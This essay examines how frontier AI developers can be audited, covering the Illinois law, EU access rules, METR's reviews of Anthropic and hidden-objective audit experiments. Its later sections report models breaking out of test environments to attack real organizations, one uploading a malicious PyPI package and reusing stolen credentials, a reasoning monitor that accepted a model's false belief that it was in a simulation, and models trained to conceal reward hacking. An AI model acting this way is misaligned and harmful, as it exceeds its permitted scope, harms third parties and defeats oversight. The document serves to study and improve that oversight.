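The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with section 10. It must describe any material deviations, explain why they happened, and recommend ways to improve compliance. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible for them have real authority. The lead auditor signs the report, which lists everyone who worked on the audit and describes their methods and the kinds of information they reviewed.

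Auditors could use the methods section to give the detail that the first DSA audits often lacked. If they wrote, for example, "we read the logs of 12 of the company's 40 dangerous-capability tests", readers could judge how thorough the audit was.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer makes the redactions itself and may remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow.

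The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and the attorney general can ask for the report, but the developer may first make the same kinds of redactions as in the public copy. This is a serious flaw, because the reasons for hiding a model's weak points from the public apply much less to a regulator bound by confidentiality. The Act exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from public-records requests, so its drafters foresaw that the state might obtain one, perhaps through a lawsuit. They could have required developers to give the state the unredacted report from the start.

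The attorney general can seek up to \$1 million for a first violation and \$3 million for each later one. Every company covered has annual revenue above \$500 million, so the maximum first fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Brundage and colleagues estimated that an audit at their second level would cost \$1 million or more, so a developer that skipped its first audit might save as much as it lost in fines. But it would also face a lawsuit and bad publicity, which would probably worry a large company more than the fine.

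### A standard that the developer writes

From 2028, section 10 requires each large frontier developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including setting thresholds for dangerous abilities, applying safeguards, using outside assessors, securing unreleased weights, and managing risks from models that only its staff use.

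The Act does not specify where the thresholds should be or how good the safeguards must be. Suppose one company promises that outside biologists will spend 100 hours trying to get weapons advice from each new model before release. If they stop after 90 hours, an auditor can report a deviation, and the attorney general can sue. A company that promises only to "assess biological risk using appropriate methods" could spend ten hours on testing and probably pass.

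The vague promise can also limit what the auditor sees. An auditor checking the first company clearly needs the biologists' time records and test logs. The second company could argue that its auditor reasonably needs only a short memo. A careful company that makes specific commitments therefore exposes itself to more scrutiny and legal risk.

A developer can also change its framework without anyone's approval, though it must publish and justify any material change within 30 days. The company that promised 100 hours could lower the figure to 20 before its next release and be judged against the new version. Auditors will need to check which version was in force when managers made each decision, since a change published after a release could otherwise hide an earlier breach.

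Some checks discourage weak frameworks. Anyone can compare the published frameworks, and a company that weakens its own must publicly explain why. The Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how a company follows its framework. When assessing internal controls, an auditor can also criticize a company that has complied with a poor framework. For example, the auditor could report that the head of safety has no power to delay a release, even if the framework never promised that power.

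But the Act asks for recommendations on how to comply better, not on how to make the framework stricter. An auditor may say that a threshold is too high, but one who wants to keep the client has little reason to do so. Under the DSA, EY likewise adopted Facebook's own definition of "frequently". An auditor could have judged that definition against the DSA's general duty to reduce risks, whereas Illinois mostly requires the company to describe its approach and then follow it.

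Experts disagree about how much testing is enough, and a number written into law in 2026 might be useless by 2028. Defenders could therefore argue that a legislature would have struggled to write better thresholds. This is a good reason not to fix detailed tests in a statute, but it is not a reason to stop a regulator from setting and updating minimum requirements.

### Auditing without settled standards

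The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" are a specific set of rules for auditing company accounts, but no equivalent exists for the safety of frontier AI. Critics of mandatory audits can therefore object that the law requires something nobody yet knows how to do, and that firms will sell opinions with no agreed meaning. The Act also doesn't specify whether the auditor must give limited or reasonable assurance, so two clean reports could rest on very different amounts of work.

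The objection is weaker for the simpler requirements. An auditor doesn't need a theory of AI safety to check whether a company published its framework, updated it on time, or reported the same test results that appear in its logs. Accountants already have general standards for examining subjects other than company accounts, and these require criteria that are relevant, objective, measurable and complete. An accountant following them should refuse to give an opinion on whether a company used "appropriate methods" unless the company had defined the term.

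Another reply is that US law began requiring audited accounts from companies selling securities to the public in the 1930s, before the profession had agreed on a full set of auditing standards. In 1938 investigators discovered that about \$19 million of the assets of McKesson & Robbins, a drug company, did not exist. Its auditors had not checked the stock in its warehouses or written to its customers to confirm their debts, because normal practice did not require it. The profession made both checks standard in 1939. If legislators had waited for complete standards, they might have waited a long time, because much of the pressure to write them came from failed audits.

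This example supports starting audits early, but it also suggests that early audits may miss serious problems. Learning from failures is less attractive with frontier models, because a major accident could do more harm than a drug company's missing stock. Auditors and standards bodies could use the delay until 2028 to run trials first.

The Act also requires an auditor to show that it is competent, including through experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. It does not say how many experts, or whether they must lead the audit. A large accounting firm might satisfy the wording by having hired a few consultants. Desai argues that safety evaluators and assurance professionals each lack some of the other's skills. This seems right, since evaluators can judge whether a test was hard enough and assurance professionals are better at spotting a missing signature.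 The Illinois law would be stronger if it required both on each audit.

### Europe's order of access

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is more explicit about source code. It imposes its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or AI that serves as a safety component in a medical device. National authorities police these systems once they are on the market. Before sale, some systems also need approval from a *notified body*, an organization that a government has authorized to assess products. The system's maker usually pays for the assessment.

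Powerful general-purpose models fall under separate rules, which the European Commission enforces itself. The table compares each examiner's access under European law with the access an Illinois auditor will have.

| Examiner | Documents and data | Source code | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois auditor, from 2028 | All materials "reasonably necessary" | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
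| EU national authority, for high-risk systems | Full access to documentation and to training and test data, where relevant and necessary | Only if necessary and other checks have failed or proved insufficient | Not mentioned in the access clauses |
| EU notified body, for high-risk systems | Technical documentation, and data where relevant and necessary | Not mentioned | Only after all other reasonable means have failed |
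| European Commission, for general-purpose models | On request | On request, as part of an evaluation | On request, as part of an evaluation |

National authorities start with a developer's documents and data, according to the European Commission's *Article 74* page. Under Article 74(12), as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, access to the data can include remote access through a programming interface, with security safeguards. Article 74(13), as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, lets the authorities see source code if they make a reasoned request and meet two conditions. They must need the code to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and checks based on the developer's data and documents must have been "exhausted or proved insufficient". The authorities must keep what they learn confidential.

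Suppose an authority suspects that a hiring program gives older applicants lower scores because of their age. It might read the developer's test reports, check how many older people appear in the training data, and ask for a new test using applications that differ only in age. If the older applicants score lower and the data doesn't explain why, the authority has a strong case for seeing the code.

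This order limits how many people see a developer's secrets, and it works well for problems that show up in tests, such as Volkswagen's defeat device, where road tests gave investigators a reason to look at the software. It works less well when tests and documents look fine. New York's DNA program had passed its validation before a defence expert found the hidden function in its code. A regulator following Article 74(13) might never have asked to see the code, because nothing would have suggested that the other checks were insufficient.

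The order also treats code as more sensitive than training data, although an auditor can often learn more about a trained model from the data. The European Commission's *Annex 7* is closer to what an auditor of a modern model needs. It gives a notified body access to the "training and trained models", including the relevant parameters, after all other reasonable means of checking the system have failed. The Commission's 2021 proposal would have given notified bodies access to source code at this point, but legislators sensibly replaced the code with the models.

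Few high-risk systems will reach that stage. Most systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, including hiring software, need only an internal check by the developer before sale. Notified bodies are involved mainly with some biometric systems and with products that already needed outside approval, such as many medical devices.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, also postponed the high-risk rules. The European Commission originally expected them to apply from August 2, 2026, or August 2, 2027, depending on the system. They are now due to apply from December 2, 2027, for sensitive uses such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products. Europe's order of access for these systems is therefore still untested, as is the Illinois audit.

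### The Commission and general-purpose models

The rules for the models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude are further along. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether its developer complies with the law, if the information it has requested is insufficient. It can also evaluate the most capable models to investigate "systemic" risks, without waiting for other information to prove inadequate. It can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluations.

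The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page describes the detailed rules, which took effect on August 10, 2026. They cover the technical means of access, the selection of experts and the protection of confidential information. A draft of these rules covered model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, according to MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*.

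This is a government inspection rather than a private audit, and it avoids some of the weaknesses of the Illinois law. The Commission, not the developer, chooses the experts, and a developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Commission decides when to evaluate a model and does not have to examine each developer every year, so a company could go a long time without an inspection. Illinois will require an audit even if nobody suspects a problem.

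Europe fills part of this gap with a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which developers can use to show that they meet their obligations. For the most capable models, companies that sign its safety chapter promise to have qualified independent evaluators test for systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. The main exceptions are when a company's model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe enough, and when the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. In the second case, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

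The second exception is understandable because there are few such evaluators, but it could become an excuse if companies offer too little money or time. The Code also asks companies to give some outside researchers free access to models after release, including versions with fewer safeguards. These evaluators test the model, whereas Illinois auditors will mainly examine the company's conduct. If a developer is subject to both, outsiders could test its model well but not check its release process except under Illinois law, or check the process but not test the model well.

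### Trade treaties and source code

Trade agreements can limit when governments may demand source code. Many companies feared that countries, China above all, would make them hand over source code before they could sell their products there, and that local competitors would then get it. The US, Mexico and Canada addressed this in Article 19.16 of their trade agreement, the USMCA, which took effect in 2020. None of the three may require access to source code, or to algorithms expressed in it, as a condition of importing, selling or using the software if its owner is a person or company from one of the other two.

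The article makes an exception for regulators and courts, which can require a company to preserve its code and make it available for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", with safeguards against disclosure. A Canadian regulator investigating an accident could therefore demand code from an American AI developer.

It is less certain whether Canada could require that developer to show its code to a private auditor every year before selling its model there. A routine audit may not count as a "specific" examination, and a firm hired by the developer is not obviously a regulatory body. Canada could reduce the risk by having a public agency order each examination, receive the code and appoint outside experts to help. This would resemble the Commission's evaluations under Article 92 more than the Illinois audit.

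These clauses matter less than their broad wording suggests. They protect foreign companies, so the USMCA does not stop Illinois from demanding code from a developer based in California. They do not explicitly mention weights, training data or test logs. The treaty covers only algorithms expressed in source code, which weakens any argument a developer might make that weights are protected because they express an algorithm. The greater danger is that a government treats the treaty as a reason not to ask for any confidential material.

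In 2023 the US also withdrew its support for similar source-code rules in talks at the World Trade Organization, saying it needed room to regulate large technology companies at home.

### Who decides who counts as an auditor

Illinois doesn't license AI auditors or approve them in advance, but several proposals elsewhere would. As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and given developers of certified models a defence against some injury lawsuits. That defence could be worth far more than an auditor's fee, so developers would have a strong reason to seek the most lenient certifier. California's AB 1405, also from 2025, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Registration wouldn't prove that an auditor was competent, but it would let future clients see past complaints.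 Virginia's HB 797 and the federal FRONTIER Act bill also address who may audit AI.

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a June 2026 discussion draft for Congress from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, included a section on audits by "independent verification organizations". Illinois lets a developer satisfy parts of the state law by following federal rules that the state designates as equivalent, but those rules must also require independent audits. Congress was at an impasse over AI legislation at the end of September, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

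For now, the main federal commitment is the voluntary accord that President Trump signed with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI on September 29, 2026. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as a one-page pact with "four layers of controls and auditing". Each company promises to monitor its models with internal controls, have an independent external auditor assess whether the controls work, and have a board committee evaluate the auditor's reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that, according to the accord, it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law. Trump called the accord "morally binding" but announced no way to enforce it.

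The accord originally had no deadlines, but in early December the companies agreed to hire their external auditors by December 31, 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By the same date, each will form an internal safety-monitoring team and announce a timetable for technical controls. They have until January 31, 2027, to adopt minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by then. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

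The companies will therefore hire auditors up to a month before they have the standards the auditors are supposed to judge them against. Early hiring could be useful if the auditors watch how managers choose the standards and record which stricter options the managers rejected. But a company might also ask its new auditor to help write the standards. The accord does not forbid this, and Desai warns that a firm that helped design a company's controls may not be objective when it later assesses them.

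## Anthropic and METR: checking training and testing from inside the company

Outsiders have already examined an AI company, ahead of the auditors that companies hire under the White House accord. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Californian nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, has reviewed risk reports by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, since 2025. In 2026 METR staff also spent eleven weeks working at the company. METR said in an early statement that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything, and it still has no settled criteria to audit against. But its work is probably the best evidence so far of what an outsider can learn about a frontier developer from documents, internal data and interviews.

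### Five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In its risk reports, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR usually reads a fuller version than the public gets, then publishes its own opinion of the argument.

The first report dealt with sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later disaster. Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR acknowledged that its methods would not work against a developer that tried to game the review. This puts the exercise near the bottom of Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels, where the auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust. Anthropic again shared an unredacted version, along with other material, for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered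 Claude Opus 4.6. METR found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in places.

The next review, which METR (2026) published in May, was much more critical. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research and development (R&D) in any field. Its evidence included a survey of how its own staff used the model. METR objected that the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and people tend to answer such questions inaccurately. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Finally, METR objected that the argument did not account for the possibility that AI might greatly accelerate AI research long before automating it fully.

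METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the report's evidence. Only later evidence, including its own tests of the model, persuaded METR that the risk was very low. An auditor could find the miscounted answer without access to the model, but could not determine from the documents alone how dangerous the model was.

METR published its original review alongside an updated one that accounted for Anthropic's planned corrections, so readers could see what the company had first got wrong. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's argument relied heavily on unpublished material, such as internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR had seen some of this material through other work with Anthropic, but did not judge whether the company was right to leave it out of the public report.

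Anthropic's next risk report came out in August 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could redact the review or veto its publication. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers made only minor changes in response to its comments. Even an unused veto makes a review less informative, because readers cannot know whether the company would have allowed a harsher one.

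METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed in November. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI-accelerated research.

Part of the disagreement was over Anthropic's statement, in the public version of its August report, that AI was speeding up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this version with the private one. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97,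 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public wording was literally true on that indicator, but a reader might have imagined a factor of 1.3. Companies often describe awkward results this way, and an auditor can catch it by comparing the published sentence with the internal figures.

### Eleven weeks at the company

Later in 2026 METR gathered its own evidence instead of only reviewing Anthropic's arguments. It asked how much faster the company was improving its models than before, and how much of the speedup came from AI helping with the research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and studied internal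 data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. METR estimated that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR settled on "around twice" but said that 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

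These ranges are far wider than an accountant would accept for a company's profit. More access would probably have narrowed them only a little, because many of the benchmarks were close to their maximum scores and there is no agreed measure of research progress. METR was more confident that growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, a question it could investigate using the company's records.

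Anthropic also withdrew one planned check before METR had reached a conclusion. METR was going to examine how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. An auditor can answer that question without access to code or weights, and a company that promises to put more resources into safety needs somebody to answer it. METR disclosed the change, as an accountant would disclose a client's refusal to provide records, but could not insist on finishing the check.

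The redactions went much further in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR states that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions but that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it aimed to protect confidential information that could accelerate other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR had to leave out important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, so it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

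Anthropic's reason for secrecy is respectable, since publishing a way to speed up AI research could speed up everyone's research. Secrecy also serves the company's commercial interests, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive mattered. Accountants keep their working papers private too, but the PCAOB's inspectors routinely check a selection of them. Nobody has the job of rechecking METR's conclusions, though they depend more on judgement than most accounting opinions do.

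### Records at each stage of building a model

Developers first train a model to predict a very large collection of text and other data. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens behaviour that scores well. The table applies to an auditor who reads no source code and never handles the weights.

| Stage | What the auditor can check | What remains unsettled |
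|---|---|---|
| Data | Licences and contracts; lists of sources; records of what staff removed and why | Whether harmful material got through; what the model learned from the rest |
| Main training | Approved plans; start and stop times; computing records; the list of saved versions | What the model can do |
| Reinforcement learning | Lists of training tasks; approvals of the scoring rules; reports of models cheating and how staff responded | Whether the scoring rewarded something nobody intended |
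| Internal tests | Plans written before the results; complete logs, including abandoned runs; the version tested | Whether the tests were hard enough and predict behaviour in real use |
| Safeguards | Filter settings and their dates; approvals of changes; which products each filter covers | How well the filters resist a new kind of attack |
| Release decision | Memos, minutes and sign-offs; objections from staff | Whether the decision was wise |
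| Internal use | When staff first got access; permissions given to AI agents; alerts and the response to them | Misbehaviour that caused no alert |

Dates are especially useful. Suppose a company promises that a senior manager will read the results of its biological-weapons tests before it releases a model. An auditor can compare when the last test ended, when the manager signed and when the company released the model. If the manager signed on Tuesday and the tests ended on Thursday, the company broke its promise, whatever the results were.

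Records help least with reinforcement learning. An auditor can confirm that somebody approved the scoring rule for a programming task, but the approval form would look the same whether the model learned to write good software or to fool the scoring program. Reports of cheating are more informative, but they exist only if staff noticed the cheating and wrote it down.

Safeguards are easier to check. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that screen for chemical and biological dangers, and that it had not noticed the gap at the time. If some requests bypassed a classifier during the gap, an auditor could have found the problem by comparing the number of requests the company served with the number the classifier screened.

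When a company uses its own AI agents internally, an auditor may have to try to defeat the controls on them as well as read about those controls. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's internal monitoring of AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. An auditor who only read the logs could have confirmed that the monitors were running, but not that an agent could evade them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which shows that one outside team can examine the same risk at several competing companies.

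### Missing runs, changing models and unrepeatable tests

An auditor can use computing records to look for runs that nobody logged. A company with 10,000 AI chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If declared runs explain 6.5 million, and repairs and idle time another 0.5 million, the remaining 200,000 still need explaining, equivalent to about 280 chips running all month. This check would reveal a substantial undeclared training run, unless staff had hidden it under the name of an approved one. But a test for dangerous abilities might need only 50 chip-hours, less than a thousandth of one per cent of the total, so the records are much less likely to reveal that somebody ran a test and deleted an embarrassing result.

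A developer also produces many versions of each model, and customers may use a different version from the one it tested. The auditor needs a register that identifies every saved version, for example by a hash, and links it to its tests and uses. The register should include unreleased models. Four Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests in 2026. One was an early version of a model that Anthropic later released, and another was for internal research.

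Even with the right version of a model, an auditor may be unable to reproduce a result, because the model's answers usually involve some randomness and small differences accumulate over a long task. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5 acted outside its instructions in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. If that was the true rate and the runs were independent, an auditor who repeated the test five times would have a 31% chance of seeing no such behaviour ((34/43)^5). The 95% confidence interval for the true rate is also wide, at roughly 11% to 35%. The auditor should therefore check whether the company reported all its runs, and compare rates rather than individual runs.

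Tests that use the live internet are even harder to repeat, because websites change. The auditor needs the complete original transcript and a record of how the test machine was set up.

Models also change after an audit. METR's November opinion on automated research concerned the models Anthropic had on July 15, almost four months earlier. By the time it appeared, METR had published a summary of its tests of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. The opinion was still useful for judging whether Anthropic had described its position honestly in August, but much less useful for judging the risk in November.

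### A test environment with internet access

Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests how well it can carry out cyberattacks. In a common exercise, the model has to break into a simulated computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and reached another company's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations.

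According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests. Neither company knew of the mistake until Anthropic searched the records. The two affected organizations that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions either.

In the case that raises the most serious concerns about the model's conduct, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library that supplies most Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials taken from that system to get further into the company's systems.

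An ordinary control could have caught the misconfiguration. Before each exercise, and again whenever the settings change, a technician tries to reach several outside addresses from the test machine, confirms that every attempt fails, and records the result. Anthropic listed careful validation of internet access before testing and real-time monitoring of the logs among the measures that might have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

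An auditor could ask both Anthropic and Irregular for the record of this check. If each thought the other was responsible, neither would have one, and the auditor would discover the problem without examining a model. Sampling the transcripts would have been a poor substitute. A sample of 59 can be enough to show that fewer than 5% of a company's payments lacked approval, but a random sample of 59 runs would have had only about a 0.25% chance of including any of the six runs.

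The first search was also incomplete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on September 9, reports a fourth incident, from January. The company had missed some transcripts in July and found them only while collecting material for METR, so the prospect of an outside review helped before METR had investigated anything.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. That is reassuring, but Claude may overlook misconduct that the Claude models under review also failed to recognize.

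### What a network check would not have revealed

In July Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. It thought the models had attacked real systems because they believed those systems were part of the exercise. An auditor who looked only at controls could have accepted this account, confirmed that technicians had closed the connection, and recommended better checks.

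By September Anthropic had acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what the models had said. It now attributed the incidents partly to what it called the models' biased reasoning and recklessness. The models tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified continuing, and they pursued the task even when this could cause harm.

Researchers gathered some of the evidence by restarting Mythos 5 partway through the incident and changing what it saw. When they made it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but still usually continued. It stopped only when the signs were unmistakable. Separate copies of the model that saw the same computer outputs without the preceding conversation were much more likely to recognize that the system was real.

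The other models failed differently. The internal research model tested whether it was on the real internet and wrongly concluded that it was on a complete replica. It eventually realized its mistake and stopped the attack, but in most reruns it continued attacking. Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. A record of network settings would not have shown any of this.

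If the environment had been sealed as intended, the attacks would not have reached anyone, but the company might not have learned how its models behaved on real systems. Its pre-release tests had not pointed to misconduct this severe. They had never included an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real.

The British test shows the same problem more directly. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, as was its normal practice at the time. An auditor who checked the environment against its approved settings might have found nothing wrong, even though the model took unauthorized actions in nine runs.

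Anthropic later tested its new monitors on the incidents. The monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. Another set, which reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the monitor also accepted the model's argument that its surroundings were simulated. An auditor could have confirmed that this second set was switched on and that staff followed up every alert, without learning that it would have raised no alert in one of the worst cases.

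Anthropic could not find a single cause for the behaviour in its training, even with full access to its models and data. An outside auditor with only a list of training tasks would have had little chance of explaining it. METR agreed to investigate the incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts and to employees, who could share confidential information.

### Embedded evaluators and their critics

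On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies to slow the improvement of their models and proposed a way for outsiders to check whether they did. Each frontier developer would give evaluators such as METR continuous access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both the training process and the finished models (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks.

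Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that METR had begun receiving this access. Six METR staff got company equipment, desks, and nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk team. The new terms, unlike those of the August report's misalignment review, do not let the company veto publication of METR's risk analysis. Anthropic can still redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but Amodei promised that it would not redact a finding merely for being unfavourable.

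Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, considers the plan naive. He argues in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an auditor with a million documents can achieve no more than one with none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he says. METR's work partly supports him. Its interviews with researchers gave it early signs that AI might soon make important contributions on its own, which the scores alone might not have shown. But he overstates the case against documents, since the survey error and the careful wording about a factor of two were both found in documents.

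Chiodo also wants an audit team to include an expert for every role in the development team, because otherwise nobody can properly check that role's work. Two and a half full-time staff cannot meet this standard at a company of Anthropic's size. They could answer one question about the pace of research, but they could not check the whole process from data to release.

His second objection is that embedded auditors will make friends with the people they are supposed to criticize. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". The concern already has some basis. According to Bot Mutiny, one member of METR's team discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had the person's work reviewed by a colleague who had no conflict. Gyges adds that some METR staff have close social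 ties to employees of AI companies, and that METR shares a research centre with some of them.

So far, METR has published awkward findings about Anthropic, including the dropped check and the extent of the redactions, but eleven weeks is too short to show whether it will keep doing so. METR took no payment from the company beyond free use of its models, but it acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access. Gyges considers this dependence decisive, because Anthropic can withdraw the authority it gave METR. This is probably a greater weakness than friendship with Anthropic's staff, which rotating staff could limit. Bank examiners also get to know the people they supervise, but a bank cannot dismiss its examiners.

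Edwards expected decisions about redaction to be "political and commercial", and Chiodo thought a company that reserved the right to withhold information had already lost the argument on safety. Chiodo goes too far, because some information about weapons or security should stay secret. But METR's November assessment showed how much a company can withhold while keeping Amodei's promise. Anthropic let METR publish an unwelcome conclusion but redacted most of the best evidence for it, which makes the conclusion easier to dismiss.

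Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that if evidence stays private, other researchers cannot help to develop ways of measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Researchers have not yet settled on a method, and companies do not make standard claims about this risk that an auditor can confirm or refute. Her argument applies less to ordinary commitments, such as promising to finish a test before release, because an auditor can already check those.

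### Reviewing compliance with a safety framework

Some developers could start with a narrower review, in which an independent reviewer assesses whether a company follows its own published rules for severe risks. Homewood, Williams and colleagues propose this in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025). They expect such reviews to improve compliance and give outsiders more confidence, but warn of leaks, extra costs and damage to a company's reputation. They think practices from other industries could reduce these problems.

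Homewood and colleagues leave several choices open, including who does the review, what information the reviewer sees, when the review happens, how much the public learns and what the company must do about the findings. For each choice, they describe minimal, more ambitious and comprehensive versions. A developer could begin with a modest review and expand it, but it might also stop at the minimum and advertise the result as an audit.

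METR's disagreement with Anthropic shows that compliance is sometimes a matter of judgment. To decide whether the company had crossed its threshold for accelerated research, a reviewer would need to choose a measure, and two competent reviewers could reach different answers from an estimate of 1.97. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also has a section on an updated threshold for automated AI research, so the reviewer must know which version applied when. The company could help by specifying in advance how it would calculate the figure and what it would do if the estimate fell close to the limit.

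Much of the routine checking would suit an internal audit team. The team could check every week that a few test environments are isolated, compare computing records with the list of declared runs, and confirm that staff had completed the fixes they promised after an incident. It would also notice changes between annual reviews. An external reviewer could then repeat a sample of the team's work, which would cost less than doing all the checks again.

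An internal team still depends on the company for its budget and its members' careers, and its value to outsiders depends on whether the board acts on its findings. Anthropic published both an internal review and METR's review of its first sabotage report. Its August 2026 report also includes Claude's review of the section on misalignment. Asking a model to look for mistakes in a long document is sensible, but Claude's opinion of how likely Claude models are to misbehave cannot count as independent.

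## Planted flaws in test models: what auditors find with and without the weights

METR found errors in Anthropic's risk reports, but nobody knows how many it missed, because nobody has a complete list of a commercial model's flaws. Researchers can get around this by planting a flaw. They train a model to misbehave in a particular way, give it to auditors who don't know what the flaw is, and count how often the auditors find it.

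### Three of four teams find a hidden aim

The best-known experiment of this kind is *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a language model to pursue "reward hacking", which means producing whatever scores well in training even if the user wanted something else. They also trained it not to admit this aim. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the aim, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

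Marks's group also introduced a technique in which the auditor gets the model to write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model that has learned to hide something when it answers as the assistant may reveal it when it writes as the user. The auditor needs to control the raw text the model receives, but doesn't need the weights.

The result is encouraging because the model had learned to resist direct questions, but four teams and one model are a tiny sample. If every team had the same independent chance of success, three successes out of four would be compatible with a chance anywhere from about 19% to 99%. The same people couldn't repeat the test because they now knew the answer. The experiment shows that auditors can find a hidden aim, but it cannot measure how much each kind of access helps.

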